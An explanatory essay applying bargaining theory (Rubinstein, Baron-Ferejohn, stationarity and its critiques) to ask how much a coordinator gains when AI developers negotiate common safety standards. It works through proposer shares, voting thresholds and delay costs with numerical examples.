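# Coordinator bargaining power in negotiations over common AI safety standards

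## The bargaining problem and what a coordinator can do

A common AI safety standard is a set of rules that several AI developers agree to follow, such as which tests a model must pass before release, who may inspect a developer's work and how fast development may go. Developers that want such a standard have to negotiate it, and most negotiations have a coordinator, which may be a company, an official or an outside body. The coordinator convenes the talks, writes the text or makes the first offer. Economists and political scientists have long studied how much a party gains from this role. Most of their models concern dividing a sum of money rather than AI, but the question now has practical importance for AI developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a joint standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

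### What developers would bargain over

A standard's strictness determines which developers it binds and how much it slows them down. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposes classifying a model as "frontier-class" once it passes certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks. Its developer would then submit it for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. A developer whose models are just above the thresholds would presumably prefer them slightly higher. A developer whose models are far above them has no stake in exactly where they are set, but may care a lot about the 30-day review period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for rules that go further, including speed limits on AI systems building their own successors.

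The tests are also open to dispute. Hassabis wants them to cover cybersecurity, biological threats and signs of deception. Developers would help design the first tests, and the standards body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could tune a model to pass.

Audit access involves trade secrets. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of a developer's tests and risk reports. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists further terms from the company's framework: a risk report at least every six months, notice of serious security incidents within 15 days, and a system for assigning evaluators so that companies cannot shop for a lenient one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like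 access and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. Whatever its merits, a rule that copies what one company already does places almost no added burden on that company and may place a considerable one on the others.

A standards body also needs funding, and Hassabis expects most of it to come from industry. Companies would have to pay for compliance too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complex certification process demands, while startups and open-source developers would find the process much harder. The leaders of the three companies also disagree about who should oversee the standards. Amodei favours a federal agency that can block a release, Hassabis an industry-funded body under federal oversight, and OpenAI's Sam Altman a US-led international forum. In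 September 2026, Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, saw little consensus among the companies on what a standard should contain.

Why would rivals with such different preferences agree to anything? A model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, gives one answer. Two profit-maximizing firms choose how fast to advance their AI capabilities, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities pass the level that safety research can handle, a disaster becomes possible, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Take two firms that start level with each other and with safety. Measured in multiples of current yearly profit, each firm's future is worth

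- 1/(r − gk) if both keep pace with safety, and
- 1/(r − k + λ) if both race forever.

Here r is the yearly discount rate, k is the rate at which each firm's profit grows when both race, g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of racing speed, and λ is the effective yearly risk of disaster. With made-up values of r = 10%, k = 5%, g = ½ and λ = 5%, pacing is worth 13.3 years of current profit to each firm and racing is worth 10, so each firm gains 3.3 years of current profit from mutual restraint.

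In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, but lasting joint restraint, or pacing, is not. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, so the firms can go on racing although both would do better by pacing. A negotiated standard looks most useful in that situation. The model leaves out negotiation, though, and its firms start out identical, so it shows that there can be a gain to share but not how real developers, with their different costs, would share it.

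### Four powers that "coordinator" can mean

The coordinator's strongest power is making the offers, which the others can only accept or refuse. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) notes that if one side makes every offer for as long as talks last, that side gets all the bargaining power. The survey leaves out models of this kind because so lopsided a procedure hardly counts as bargaining. More often, the right to make offers passes from party to party.

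*Drafting without a vote* is formally weaker. A chair or secretariat writes the text, the parties amend it, and only the parties decide. Any influence the drafter has must come from writing the text that everyone else has to argue against. A standards body would have roughly this power if it wrote test protocols that developers could decline to adopt.

A coordinator can also negotiate with each party separately. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, the fees that firms pay for access to a language model. The model's provider bargains privately with each firm, and the two sides take turns proposing a fee over several rounds. Each pair treats all the other deals as given. So when the provider and one firm work out what they would lose if talks broke down, they compare a deal with a world in which every other firm has access and this one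 does not. A developer negotiating alone with a coordinator over a safety standard would similarly assume that the others will sign, and compare signing with being the only one that does not.

The last option is *convening only*, in which the coordinator invites the parties, books the room and sets the dates, but writes and proposes nothing. Control of the calendar matters in the two-party model below, even though convening may look like no power at all.

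One party can hold several of these roles at once, as when a developer hosts the talks, circulates the first draft and then votes on it. Even so, it would be a mistake to assume that a result about the right to make offers also applies to a chair who only drafts.

### Offers, replies and fallbacks

Bargaining models reduce talks to offers and replies. For example, developer A might propose to keep 60 of a joint gain of 100 and give developer B 40. The talks end if B accepts. They may also end if B refuses, in which case both developers get their *fallback*, such as the outcome under today's practice or a coming law. If the law would leave B with 20, B would reject an offer of 15 but accept 21.

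A can work this out in advance by *backward induction*, which means solving the last step first and then the step before it, with each party expecting the others to act in their own interest later. A knows that B will take 21 at the final step, so A has no reason to offer 40.

An agreement is worth less the later the parties reach it. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the fraction of its value that an agreement keeps if the parties reach it one round later. With δ = 0.9, a share of 100 is worth 90 today if it comes next round and 81 if it comes the round after. A party's *continuation value* is what it expects to get if it rejects the current offer and the talks go on. If B thinks it equally likely to end up with 60 or 40 next round, it expects 50, which is worth 45 today. B is therefore better off accepting an offer today only if it exceeds 45.

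With more than two parties, the voting rule matters. *Orchestrating Organizational Politics* (Fu, Wu and Zhu, 2024) defines voting rules by k, the number of votes a proposal needs, including the proposer's own. If k equals the number of parties, the rule is *unanimity*, and any one party can block a proposal. If k is just over half, the rule is *majority rule*. If k is 1, the proposer decides alone. In the paper's model, as in most of this literature, a proposer wins the votes it needs by offering each supporter its continuation value, and gives the other parties nothing. Suppose five developers are dividing 100, and the four who aren't proposing would each settle for 10. Under unanimity, the proposer gives up 40 and keeps 60. Under majority rule, it gives 10 to each of two developers and keeps 80.

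Finally, many results describe a *stationary equilibrium*, in which no party's behaviour depends on what happened in earlier rounds. A developer that has refused three offers gets the same next offer as one that has refused none. This makes the mathematics tractable, but it is a strong assumption about beliefs. If one side was expected to offer an even split but has demanded 60 in every round, under this assumption the other side must still expect an even split in the next. Binmore and colleagues find this hard to justify for two-party talks and do without it. With three or more parties, the assumption is harder to avoid because the equilibrium is no longer unique without some such restriction.

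### Two parties, from one offer to unlimited rounds

In *Bargaining with Alternating Offers*, Battigalli (2023) develops the two-party theory first for a single offer, then for two rounds, and then for unlimited rounds. Suppose A and B are dividing a gain of 1, each gets zero without a deal, and both have the same discount factor δ.

In the *ultimatum game*, A makes B a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. B gets nothing by refusing, so B accepts any positive amount and A keeps almost everything. This is the most extreme form of the proposer's advantage.

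Now give B a counteroffer if it refuses. That second round is an ultimatum with the roles reversed, so B would take the whole gain, worth δ today. A therefore has to offer δ in the first round and keeps 1 − δ. With δ = 0.9, A's share has collapsed from 1 to 0.1, although A still makes the first offer. Add a third round, in which A proposes again, and A is back up to 0.91. In general, with T rounds the first proposer gets

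(1 − (−δ)ᵀ) / (1 + δ).

At δ = 0.9, the first proposer's share is 0.34 with ten rounds and 0.69 with eleven, so in short negotiations the advantage belongs to whoever makes the last offer. In talks on a standard, the power to announce a final session and make the final proposal would therefore be far more valuable to a coordinator than the opening draft. The advantage shrinks as the number of rounds grows, and the first proposer gets about 0.52 with fifty rounds and about 0.53 with fifty-one.

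Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982 removes the last round altogether. The parties alternate offers until one of them accepts, and backward induction has no final step to start from. The quickest way to a solution uses the fact that the game looks the same every time a party is about to propose. Call the proposer's share x. If the responder refuses, it becomes the proposer next round and gets x then, which is worth δx now. So the current proposer must offer δx, and will not offer more:

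x = 1 − δx, and therefore x = 1/(1 + δ).

The responder gets the remainder, δ/(1 + δ), and they agree in the first round.

This shortcut assumes that every proposer gets the same x, which is open to question. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a proof that does not need the assumption, and Ray (2006) gives a compact version in *Binding Agreements I*. Let M be the most that a proposer could get in any equilibrium and m the least. A responder who refuses can get at most M next round, so it accepts anything above δM today, and hence m ≥ 1 − δM. A responder who refuses also gets at least m next round, so it won't accept less than δm today, and hence M ≤ 1 − δm. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives m ≥ 1 − δ + δ²m, which rearranges to m ≥ 1/(1 + δ). Substituting the first into the second gives M ≤ 1/(1 + δ). Since m cannot exceed M, both equal 1/(1 + δ), so there is only one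 equilibrium division.

The proof relies heavily on ruling out empty threats. Suppose B vows to refuse anything below 0.7. If A believed the vow, A would give in, and Ray shows that any division can survive as an equilibrium if threats like this go unexamined. But if A offers 0.65, refusing gets B at best 0.7 a round later, which is worth 0.63 now with δ = 0.9. B would do better to accept, so A has no reason to believe the vow.

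How big is the advantage of going first? It depends entirely on δ:

| δ | Proposer's share | Responder's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.497 |

As δ approaches 1, 1/(1 + δ) approaches one half and the proposer's advantage disappears. This happens because the proposer can extract only what the responder would lose by waiting one round, and that loss approaches zero.

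A round is the time it takes to make a counteroffer, so δ depends on the meeting schedule as well as on the parties' patience. Suppose an agreement loses 10% of its value for each year of delay. The proposer gets 0.526 if a counteroffer takes a year, 0.502 if it takes a month, and 0.5005 if it takes a week. A convener therefore has a little power through scheduling. Letting a first draft stand for a year before the next session gives its author a modest advantage, and holding weekly sessions removes nearly all of it.

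### How far the two-party result carries

A difference in patience can easily outweigh the advantage of making the first offer. If the first proposer has discount factor δ₁ and the other party has δ₂, the first proposer gets a share of (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). If A makes the first offer with a discount factor of 0.9 and B has 0.95, A gets only 0.34. A developer under pressure to release its next model could be in A's position even if it chairs the talks.

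A fallback also works differently here than in the ultimatum game, where every improvement in it raises the responder's share. Suppose B can walk out after refusing an offer and rely on a law worth 0.3 to it. At δ = 0.9, B would get 0.474 without leaving, so its threat to leave is not credible and the deal does not change. If the law is worth 0.6 to B, then B gets exactly 0.6. Binmore and colleagues report this result from work by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton. It depends on when a party can leave. If a party can walk out right after the *other* side has refused, there are several equilibria, and in some of them a threat to leave does work.

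The form of the delay cost matters even more. If each side loses a fixed amount per round instead of a percentage, say 0.01 for A and 0.02 for B, the first proposer, A, gets everything. If the two amounts are swapped, A gets only 0.01, even though it still proposes first. I don't expect real developers to behave like this, but the prediction depends on whether they lose a fraction of the gain or a fixed amount when talks are delayed, and nobody has measured which.

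A further problem is that the two-party model may give no definite prediction when rounds are quick and the parties have few options. For example, if they can divide a dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues think money is usually divisible enough for this not to matter. Safety standards may be less divisible, since the number of required evaluators must be a whole number and a test is either in the protocol or not.

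Parties that know the right to propose is valuable will also compete for it. In the model of Fu and colleagues, they spend effort to become the proposer, which reduces what the position is worth to them. *Equilibrium analysis of N-seller and N-buyer Bargaining Games* (Li, 2015) instead lets two parties bid for the first move. If both have the same discount factor δ, the winning price is (1 − δ)/2 of the total, or 0.05 at δ = 0.9, and each party has one half after the payment.

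### Three measures of the advantage

With two parties an equal share is always one half, so it makes no difference whether one reports the proposer's share or its distance from equality. Once the number of parties n changes, it does. Write s for *the proposer's share* of the total gain. Its *excess over an equal share* is s − 1/n, and its *ratio to an equal share* is s divided by 1/n, or ns. The following shares are invented, to show how the measures can part ways:

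| Parties | Proposer's share | Excess over an equal share | Ratio to an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.6 |

As more developers join, the share falls, the ratio rises, and the excess rises and then falls. Whether a coordinator's advantage shrinks therefore depends on which measure is used.

Whether to use the excess or the ratio depends on the question. The excess is what the other parties jointly give up, so it is relevant to how much the right to propose is worth to a developer that would otherwise get an equal share. The ratio describes how lopsided the deal is. Neither measures a single responder's loss. If the responders split the remainder equally, each falls short of an equal share by 0.10 with two parties, 0.08 with three and 0.05 with four. In this example, each new member makes the deal more lopsided but gives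 each responder less reason to contest it.

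## How the proposer's share changes with the number of parties

Predicting the proposer's share among n parties requires specifying who proposes after a refusal and how many parties have to agree, questions that hardly arise with two parties. Three combinations are standard: unanimity with a fixed rotation of proposers, unanimity with a randomly drawn proposer, and majority rule with a randomly drawn proposer. In each version below, the parties divide a fixed gain of 1, have the same discount factor δ and get nothing if they never agree. The derivations all assume a stationary equilibrium, and with three or more parties the results depend heavily on that assumption.

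### Unanimity with a fixed rotation

Suppose n parties take turns proposing in a fixed order, and a deal needs everyone's consent. Party k would wait k rounds for its turn, so the current proposer is party 0 and the last in line is party n − 1. Party k's share is xₖ.

If anyone refuses today's offer, everybody moves up one place in the queue. Party k will then be where party k − 1 is now, and in a stationary equilibrium it will get what that position gets, xₖ₋₁. That is worth δxₖ₋₁ today, so the proposer offers exactly this much:

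xₖ = δxₖ₋₁, and therefore xₖ = δᵏx₀.

The shares have to add up to 1, so x₀(1 + δ + δ² + … + δⁿ⁻¹) = 1, which gives the proposer

x₀ = (1 − δ)/(1 − δⁿ).

With n = 2 this is Rubinstein's 1/(1 + δ). With three parties and δ = 0.9, the shares are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30.

Each party gets 10% less than the one ahead of it in the queue, however many parties there are. Proposing is therefore only slightly better than being next in line, but much better than being last in a long queue. With eleven parties, the proposer gets 0.146 and the last in line gets 0.051. A coordinator who sets the speaking order but never speaks would decide which party gets the smallest share.

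### Unanimity with a random draw

Now suppose that a lottery picks the proposer in every round, with equal chances for all. Before the draw the parties are in identical positions, and they expect to agree at once on a division of 1, so each expects 1/n. A party that refuses today's offer has to wait a round for that expectation, which makes it worth δ/n now. The proposer has to pay this price to all n − 1 others and keeps

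1 − δ(n − 1)/n.

With two parties and δ = 0.9, the proposer keeps 0.55, slightly more than the 0.526 it would get under alternating offers. The lottery gives a responder that refuses only an even chance of making the next offer, which it would be certain to make under alternation, so it will accept less today.

### Majority rule

David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of majority bargaining in 1989, with legislatures in mind. Baranski and Morton (2020) describe its procedure in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*. A lottery with equal chances picks a member to propose a division of the gain, which nobody can amend. If more than half of the members vote for it, it passes and the talks end. Otherwise the gain shrinks by the factor δ and the lottery picks again.

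Let n be odd, so that the proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides its own. It buys that many, offers the other parties nothing, and picks its partners at random. To find the price of a vote, write v for what a party expects at the start of a round. With probability 1/n it becomes the proposer, pays δv to each of (n − 1)/2 partners and keeps the rest. With probability (n − 1)/n someone else proposes, and then it has an even chance of being a partner and receiving δv. So

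v = (1/n)·[1 − δv(n − 1)/2] + [(n − 1)/n]·½·δv.

The two terms in δv cancel, leaving v = 1/n. A vote therefore costs δ/n, the same as under unanimity. Parties are less likely to be paid for their vote under majority rule, but they earn more when they propose, and the two effects offset each other exactly. The proposer's advantage is larger only because it needs fewer votes:

1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n).

The same reasoning covers the rules in between. If a proposal needs k votes including the proposer's own, the proposer gives shares to k − 1 other developers and keeps 1 − δ(k − 1)/n. With five developers and δ = 0.9, it keeps 0.64 if three votes are enough, 0.46 if it needs four and 0.28 if it needs all five. Each extra vote required moves 0.18 from the proposer to a developer that would otherwise get nothing. For a standards body writing its own charter, the choice of threshold could matter much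 more than who makes the proposal on a given day.

A deadline has less effect here than in the two-party model, where the party with the last offer did best. Whoever proposes in the last round still takes everything, but each party has a 1 in n chance of being drawn as that proposer. Before the draw, each party therefore still expects 1/n, and a proposer in any earlier round must still offer δ/n for each vote it needs. A coordinator that can announce a final session gains little from doing so unless it also knows who will propose last.

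Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, use a version of the game with a last round and δ = 0.5. Their predicted shares for three parties, 83% under majority rule and 66% under unanimity, match the formulas apart from rounding. For seven parties they report 76% and 52%, while the formulas give 79% and 57%. The results differ because they set the share offered for each vote at 8% of the total, although δ/n is 7.1%.

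The ban on amendments may be the model's least realistic assumption for talks on a standard, where the parties normally negotiate the text line by line. Baron and Ferejohn also studied an *open rule*, under which another randomly chosen member can either send the proposal to a vote or offer an amendment. The proposer then has reason to satisfy more than a bare majority, since any member might be chosen next, and they concluded that this makes the division more equal. Britz and Gersbach (2026) reworked the analysis in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* and found longer delays and less equal divisions than the original paper predicted. Letting everyone amend the draft might therefore limit the drafter's advantage less than the 1989 result suggested.

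### What happens as parties join

The proposer's share at δ = 0.9 is as follows.

| Parties | Unanimity, fixed rotation | Unanimity, random draw | Majority, random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Limit for very large n | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The share falls in every column, but towards different limits. Under unanimity it approaches 1 − δ, the part of the gain that a round of delay would destroy. However many responders there are, together they would lose only that part by waiting a round, so the proposer cannot extract more. Under majority rule the share approaches 1 − δ/2 and never drops below one half, because the proposer gives nothing to almost half of the parties.

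The other two measures go up. These are the figures for the two versions with a random draw, again at δ = 0.9:

| Parties | Excess over an equal share, unanimity | Ratio to an equal share, unanimity | Excess over an equal share, majority | Ratio to an equal share, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 | 1.2 | 0.37 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 1.4 | 0.44 | 3.2 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 6.5 |

In Baron and Ferejohn's model, the proposer's share falls as the group grows, but its advantage over an equal share rises. Going from three members to eleven, the proposer's share drops from 0.70 to 0.59, while an equal share drops much faster, from 0.33 to 0.09. Baranski and Morton describe the first effect when they write that the model predicts a share that falls with group size. Squintani's lecture on the model, in *Models of Elections*, describes the second when it lists the result that the proposer's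 advantage increases with the number of legislators. Both statements are correct.

Under unanimity with a random draw, the ratio of the proposer's share to an equal share is 1 + (1 − δ)(n − 1), so each new party adds 1 − δ to it, or 0.1 in the table. The proposer's excess over an equal share also rises, but only towards 1 − δ. Because this excess comes from more responders as n grows, each falls short of an equal share by less. The shortfall is (1 − δ)/n, which is 0.033 with three parties and 0.009 with eleven.

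The analysis so far holds the total gain fixed as the group grows, which may be wrong for a safety standard. A standard that binds five leading developers presumably reduces the risk of disaster more than one that binds three. Suppose that each party adds 1 to the total, so that n parties divide n. The proposer then receives its share multiplied by n, which equals the ratio of its share to an equal share. Under unanimity, this amount rises from 1.2 with three parties to 2.0 with eleven, although the share falls from 0.40 to 0.18. A coordinator with the right to propose would then want more developers to join, even though its share would be smaller.

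### When delay costs almost nothing

With two parties, or any fixed number under unanimity, the proposer's advantage vanishes as δ approaches 1, whether the proposers rotate or a lottery picks them. At δ = 0.99 and eleven parties, the proposer gets 0.096 under rotation and 0.100 under the lottery, compared with an equal share of 0.091.

Under majority rule, the proposer's share approaches (n + 1)/(2n) as δ approaches 1, which is 0.67 with three parties, 0.60 with five and 0.55 with eleven. The proposer must give very patient parties a full equal share for their votes, but it still gives nothing to almost half of the parties and keeps what they would have received. Frequent meetings therefore do little to reduce the proposer's advantage under majority rule, although they nearly eliminate it under unanimity.

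Under unanimity, the ratio of the proposer's share to an equal share depends on the product (1 − δ)(n − 1), so adding parties raises the ratio more when each round of delay destroys more of the agreement's value. Suppose again that an agreement loses 10% of its value for each year of delay, and that eleven developers negotiate. The proposer gets 2.0 times an equal share if a round takes a year, 1.09 times if it takes a month and 1.02 times if it takes a week.

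Larger groups probably also need longer rounds, because more legal and technical teams have to read each draft. If a round takes one month per developer, the ratio rises from 1.05 with three developers to 1.92 with eleven. With eleven developers and three-month rounds, it would be only 1.26. Slower rounds therefore account for most of the increase in this example, so a convener could limit the drafter's advantage more by speeding up replies than by restricting membership.

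### Almost any division can be an equilibrium

The main objection to these formulas is that they depend on stationarity. Shaked and Sutton's proof gave a single division in the two-party model without that assumption, but nothing similar is available for three or more patient parties. According to Carvalho's *Multiplayer Bargaining with Delayed Agreement* (2015), the best-known result in the field is that, under unanimity, *every* division is the outcome of some equilibrium. He credits the idea to Avner Shaked, who never published it, and the first proof to María Herrero's 1985 doctoral thesis, which covers three parties and δ above one half.

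Shaked's construction makes the parties' expectations depend on what has happened so far in the negotiation. Suppose developers A, B and C take turns proposing, δ = 0.9, and it is A's turn. Everyone expects a division of 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.8 for C. Why would A propose this division when the stationary equilibrium would give it 0.37?

Say A tries the stationary division instead and offers B 0.33 and C 0.30. In this equilibrium, once a proposer asks for more than its expected share, everyone expects the whole gain to go to one of the responders who was offered less than half, say B. B turns down the 0.33 because it will get everything next round, which is worth 0.9 now. B then demands the whole gain, and A and C accept because refusing would only lead to another round in which everyone still expects B to get everything. A ends up with nothing and would have done better to propose the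 original 0.1.

The punishment holds because the same rule applies to it, so any party that departs from the expected division loses the whole gain to another party. If B's demand failed and C had the next turn, C might try to keep 0.2 and offer B 0.8. That would leave A with nothing, so expectations would switch to A getting everything, and A would refuse.

With two parties the threat would fail, since A could offer B 0.9 today and keep 0.1. With three parties, A would have to offer 0.9 to both B and C, since the rule uses A's offer to determine who will benefit. Those offers would total 1.8, and A has only 1 to give.

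The same argument gives the threshold for any number of parties. A proposer needs δ for each of the n − 1 others, and cannot afford it if (n − 1)δ is at least 1, so any division can be an equilibrium once

δ ≥ 1/(n − 1).

The threshold is 0.5 with three parties, 0.25 with five and 0.1 with eleven, so the condition gets easier to meet as the group grows. With eleven developers, the objection applies to the formula for the proposer's share under unanimity unless one round of delay destroys more than nine-tenths of the agreement's value.

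Hans Haller pointed out in 1986 that even this threshold can disappear. Carvalho sets out the strategy for parties that vote at the same time. If A departs from it, B and C both refuse. Neither gains by switching to yes, whatever δ is, because the other's refusal still blocks the proposal. This seems weak at low δ, because a responder may be refusing an offer it would accept if it thought its own vote decided the outcome. Shaked's version avoids this problem, since the party that refuses expects to do better by refusing.

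Carvalho adds two equilibria in which the parties fail to agree promptly. In one, they reject every proposal until a chosen round and then accept the expected division. In the other, they never agree. Each proposer demands the whole gain of 1, and each responder accepts only a proposal that gives it the whole gain. No proposal can satisfy two such responders, so no party can do better by changing its own behaviour, and all of them get nothing.

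Under majority rule, too, any division is possible if the parties are patient enough. *Baron Ferejohn (1989)*, a set of study notes on the 1989 paper, gives the condition for five or more parties as δ > (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)), which is 0.875 for five parties and 0.65 for eleven. This is stricter than the condition under unanimity because one refusal no longer stops a proposal. To defeat a greedy proposer, the other parties have to reward a whole majority for voting no, and the gain must be large enough to reward all of them. At δ = 0.9, the condition holds for both five and eleven parties, so the majority shares in the table are not the only possible ones. For three patient parties under the same rule, *Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Majoritarian Bargaining* (2018) constructs equilibria with arbitrarily long delay.

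A fixed last round determines the division between two parties, but not the division under majority rule. *Legislative bargaining and coalition formation* (2002) shows that three or more rounds are enough to produce a continuum of equilibrium divisions. This is because a majority proposer, unlike one that needs everyone's consent, can choose among partners who would all accept the same share. It therefore loses nothing by favouring those who behaved well in an earlier round and leaving out those who did not. Expectations about these choices then affect what parties will accept at the start.

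This matters in practice to a coordinator because an equal division can be an equilibrium. If every developer expects equal burdens, and expects the others to punish anyone who proposes something else, the party that makes the first offer gets the same share as everyone else. The right to propose is worth the amounts in the tables only if developers don't have these expectations.

### The case for stationarity

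One defence of continuing to use the stationary equilibrium is that it is simple. In *Multiperson Bargaining and Strategic Complexity*, Chatterjee and Sabourian (2000) assume that parties prefer the simpler of two strategies that earn the same. Shaked's equilibrium requires each party to have a different planned response to every possible departure. Nobody departs in equilibrium, so these responses are never used, and a party that dislikes complexity would drop them.

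By itself, this preference limits how long agreement can take and leads to stationary behaviour, but it does not single out one division. When Chatterjee and Sabourian combine complexity costs with noise, only the division from the stationary equilibrium survives. Under unanimity with a fixed rotation, that division gives the proposer a share of (1 − δ)/(1 − δⁿ).

Another, simpler reason to doubt the more elaborate equilibria is that they require all parties to switch, at once and without discussion, to the same new expectation after any unexpected offer. Parties who did nothing wrong can also lose out. In the example above, C was due to receive 0.8 but ended up with nothing because A asked for too much. In real talks, C would probably object and look for a deal with A that left both of them better off, but the model doesn't allow for that conversation.

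The evidence on how people behave is mixed. Baranski and Morton pooled the majority-rule experiments published through 2018 and found that most groups agreed without delay and that proposers most often paid only a minimum winning coalition, both as the stationary equilibrium predicts. But when a proposal failed, people who had disliked their share went on to punish the failed proposer in the next round. There was also moderate evidence that they punished those who had voted for it. Stationarity rules out this kind of grudge. (How large the proposers' shares were in the laboratory is a separate question, and one on which the model does worse.)

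Stationarity would be an unusually poor assumption for leading AI developers. There are only a few of them, they know each other well, and they will negotiate again over later versions of any standard. A company that demanded too much in one draft should expect its rivals to remember. It seems safer to use the formulas as a benchmark for what proposal power can yield when the parties have no shared idea of a fair division, and to expect the proposer to get less when they do.

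### When the gain depends on who joins

Even if stationarity holds, the formulas also depend on the gain being the same whichever parties make the deal. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a lottery picks a proposer, who either passes or names a coalition and a division of what that coalition produces. If all its members accept, the coalition forms and the talks end. Different coalitions can produce different amounts, and adding a member can reduce the total.

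With these changes, the same parties under the same rules can have several stationary equilibria with different expected payoffs. In one of Evdokimov's examples, this happens because delay creates a feedback loop. One party lowers the value of any coalition it joins, so it may prefer to pass when the lottery picks it. The more often it passes, the more often the other parties keep their expected payoffs instead of being left out of a coalition. Their expected payoffs therefore rise, they must be offered more to join a coalition, and the first party has even more reason to pass. If it seldom passes, their expected payoffs fall and it has less reason to pass. A second example also has more than one stationary outcome, though it has only three parties, no delay, and coalitions that always gain value from a new member.

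This result does not change the shares in the tables. Hülya Eraslan had already shown that stationary payoffs are unique when every successful coalition divides the same fixed sum, even if the parties differ in patience and in their chances of proposing. Evdokimov obtains her result as a special case of his own. He also proves uniqueness for a wider class of problems, provided that agreement is always immediate and the parties are *gross substitutes* for one another. Roughly, this means that when one potential partner demands more, a proposer does not become less willing to include the others. In that class, a party that adds more to every coalition it joins gets a strictly higher expected payoff, and greater patience never lowers a party's expected payoff.

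Developers may well fail the substitutes condition. Two rivals are complements if a standard is worth little unless both sign, because each would race ahead if the other stayed out. If one demanded too much to sign, a proposer would lose interest in the other as well. Strict unanimity avoids this problem because only one coalition can form. But if some developers can go ahead without the rest, and the standard's value depends on which ones do, even a stationary model may not give a single value for the right to propose.

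## Permanent, rotating and predictable proposers

The proposer's advantage depends on who may propose after a rejection. A coordinator that keeps the right to propose throughout the talks does much better than it would under Baron and Ferejohn's lottery, in which nobody knows in advance who will propose next. A coordinator that loses the right after one failed proposal can end up with less than everyone else.

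### A coordinator that makes every proposal

Suppose the coordinator is one of n parties dividing a gain of 1. It makes the proposal in every round, and every party's fallback is zero. In a stationary equilibrium, a responder expects the same amount v in each round. The coordinator never offers a responder more than the value of waiting, which is δv today, where δ is the discount factor. So v can be at most δv, and since δ is below 1, v must be zero. Responders therefore accept any positive share, however small, and the coordinator takes the whole gain.

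This argument does not depend on the number of parties or the voting rule. The coordinator's share is 1 whether there are three parties or eleven, so its excess over an equal share rises from 0.67 to 0.91.

If the talks have no fixed end, the result requires stationarity as well as the exclusive right to propose, because Shaked's construction works here too. With two responders and δ above one half, an equal division can be an equilibrium if everyone expects that a coordinator that offers less will have to give the whole gain to one of the responders in the next round. A known last round rules this out, because the coordinator would take everything in that round and therefore in every earlier one.

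The responders must also be unable to commit in advance to rejecting low offers. If a developer could irrevocably promise to refuse anything below 0.2, the coordinator would have to give it 0.2 whenever it needed that developer's vote. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, study promises like this that hold only with some probability. They find that an inefficient equilibrium always exists under unanimity, so such promises can harm the group as well as protect the party that makes them.

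Finally, the coordinator must be able to commit not to reopen the talks after an agreement. *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2019) cites a 2011 model by Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong in which a single agenda-setter gets less because it cannot commit to its future proposals. In that model, each agreement becomes the fallback for the next proposal. A developer asked to help cut a rival's share therefore has a reason to protect the rival, because its own share could be cut next. The assumption that the coordinator can commit looks especially doubtful for AI safety standards, because any standards body will have to revise its tests as models improve.

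### Knowing who proposes next

Under majority rule, a proposer may be able to take everything even if it proposes only once. Suppose developers A, B and C negotiate for at most three rounds, and two votes are enough to pass a proposal. A proposes first, B second and C third. Everyone knows this order, and delay costs nothing. If all three proposals fail, A gets 0.6, B gets 0.3 and C gets 0.1. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and Exploiting Weak Coalition Partners in Legislative Bargaining*, solve this example by backward induction:

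- In round three, C needs one more vote. B's costs 0.3 and A's costs 0.6, so C pays B, keeps 0.7 and leaves A with nothing.
- In round two, A expects nothing from round three. B therefore gets A's vote for almost nothing and keeps almost the whole gain, which leaves C with nothing.
- In round one, C expects nothing from round two. A therefore gets C's vote for almost nothing and keeps almost the whole gain.

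Swapping A's and C's fallbacks does not help C. C could then keep 0.9 in round three, but it would demand too large a share for its vote in round two, so B would still give it nothing. C would therefore still accept almost nothing from A in round one. A takes everything for nearly any fallbacks. According to *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025), the only exception is when the fallbacks give A and B exactly 0.5 each and C nothing.

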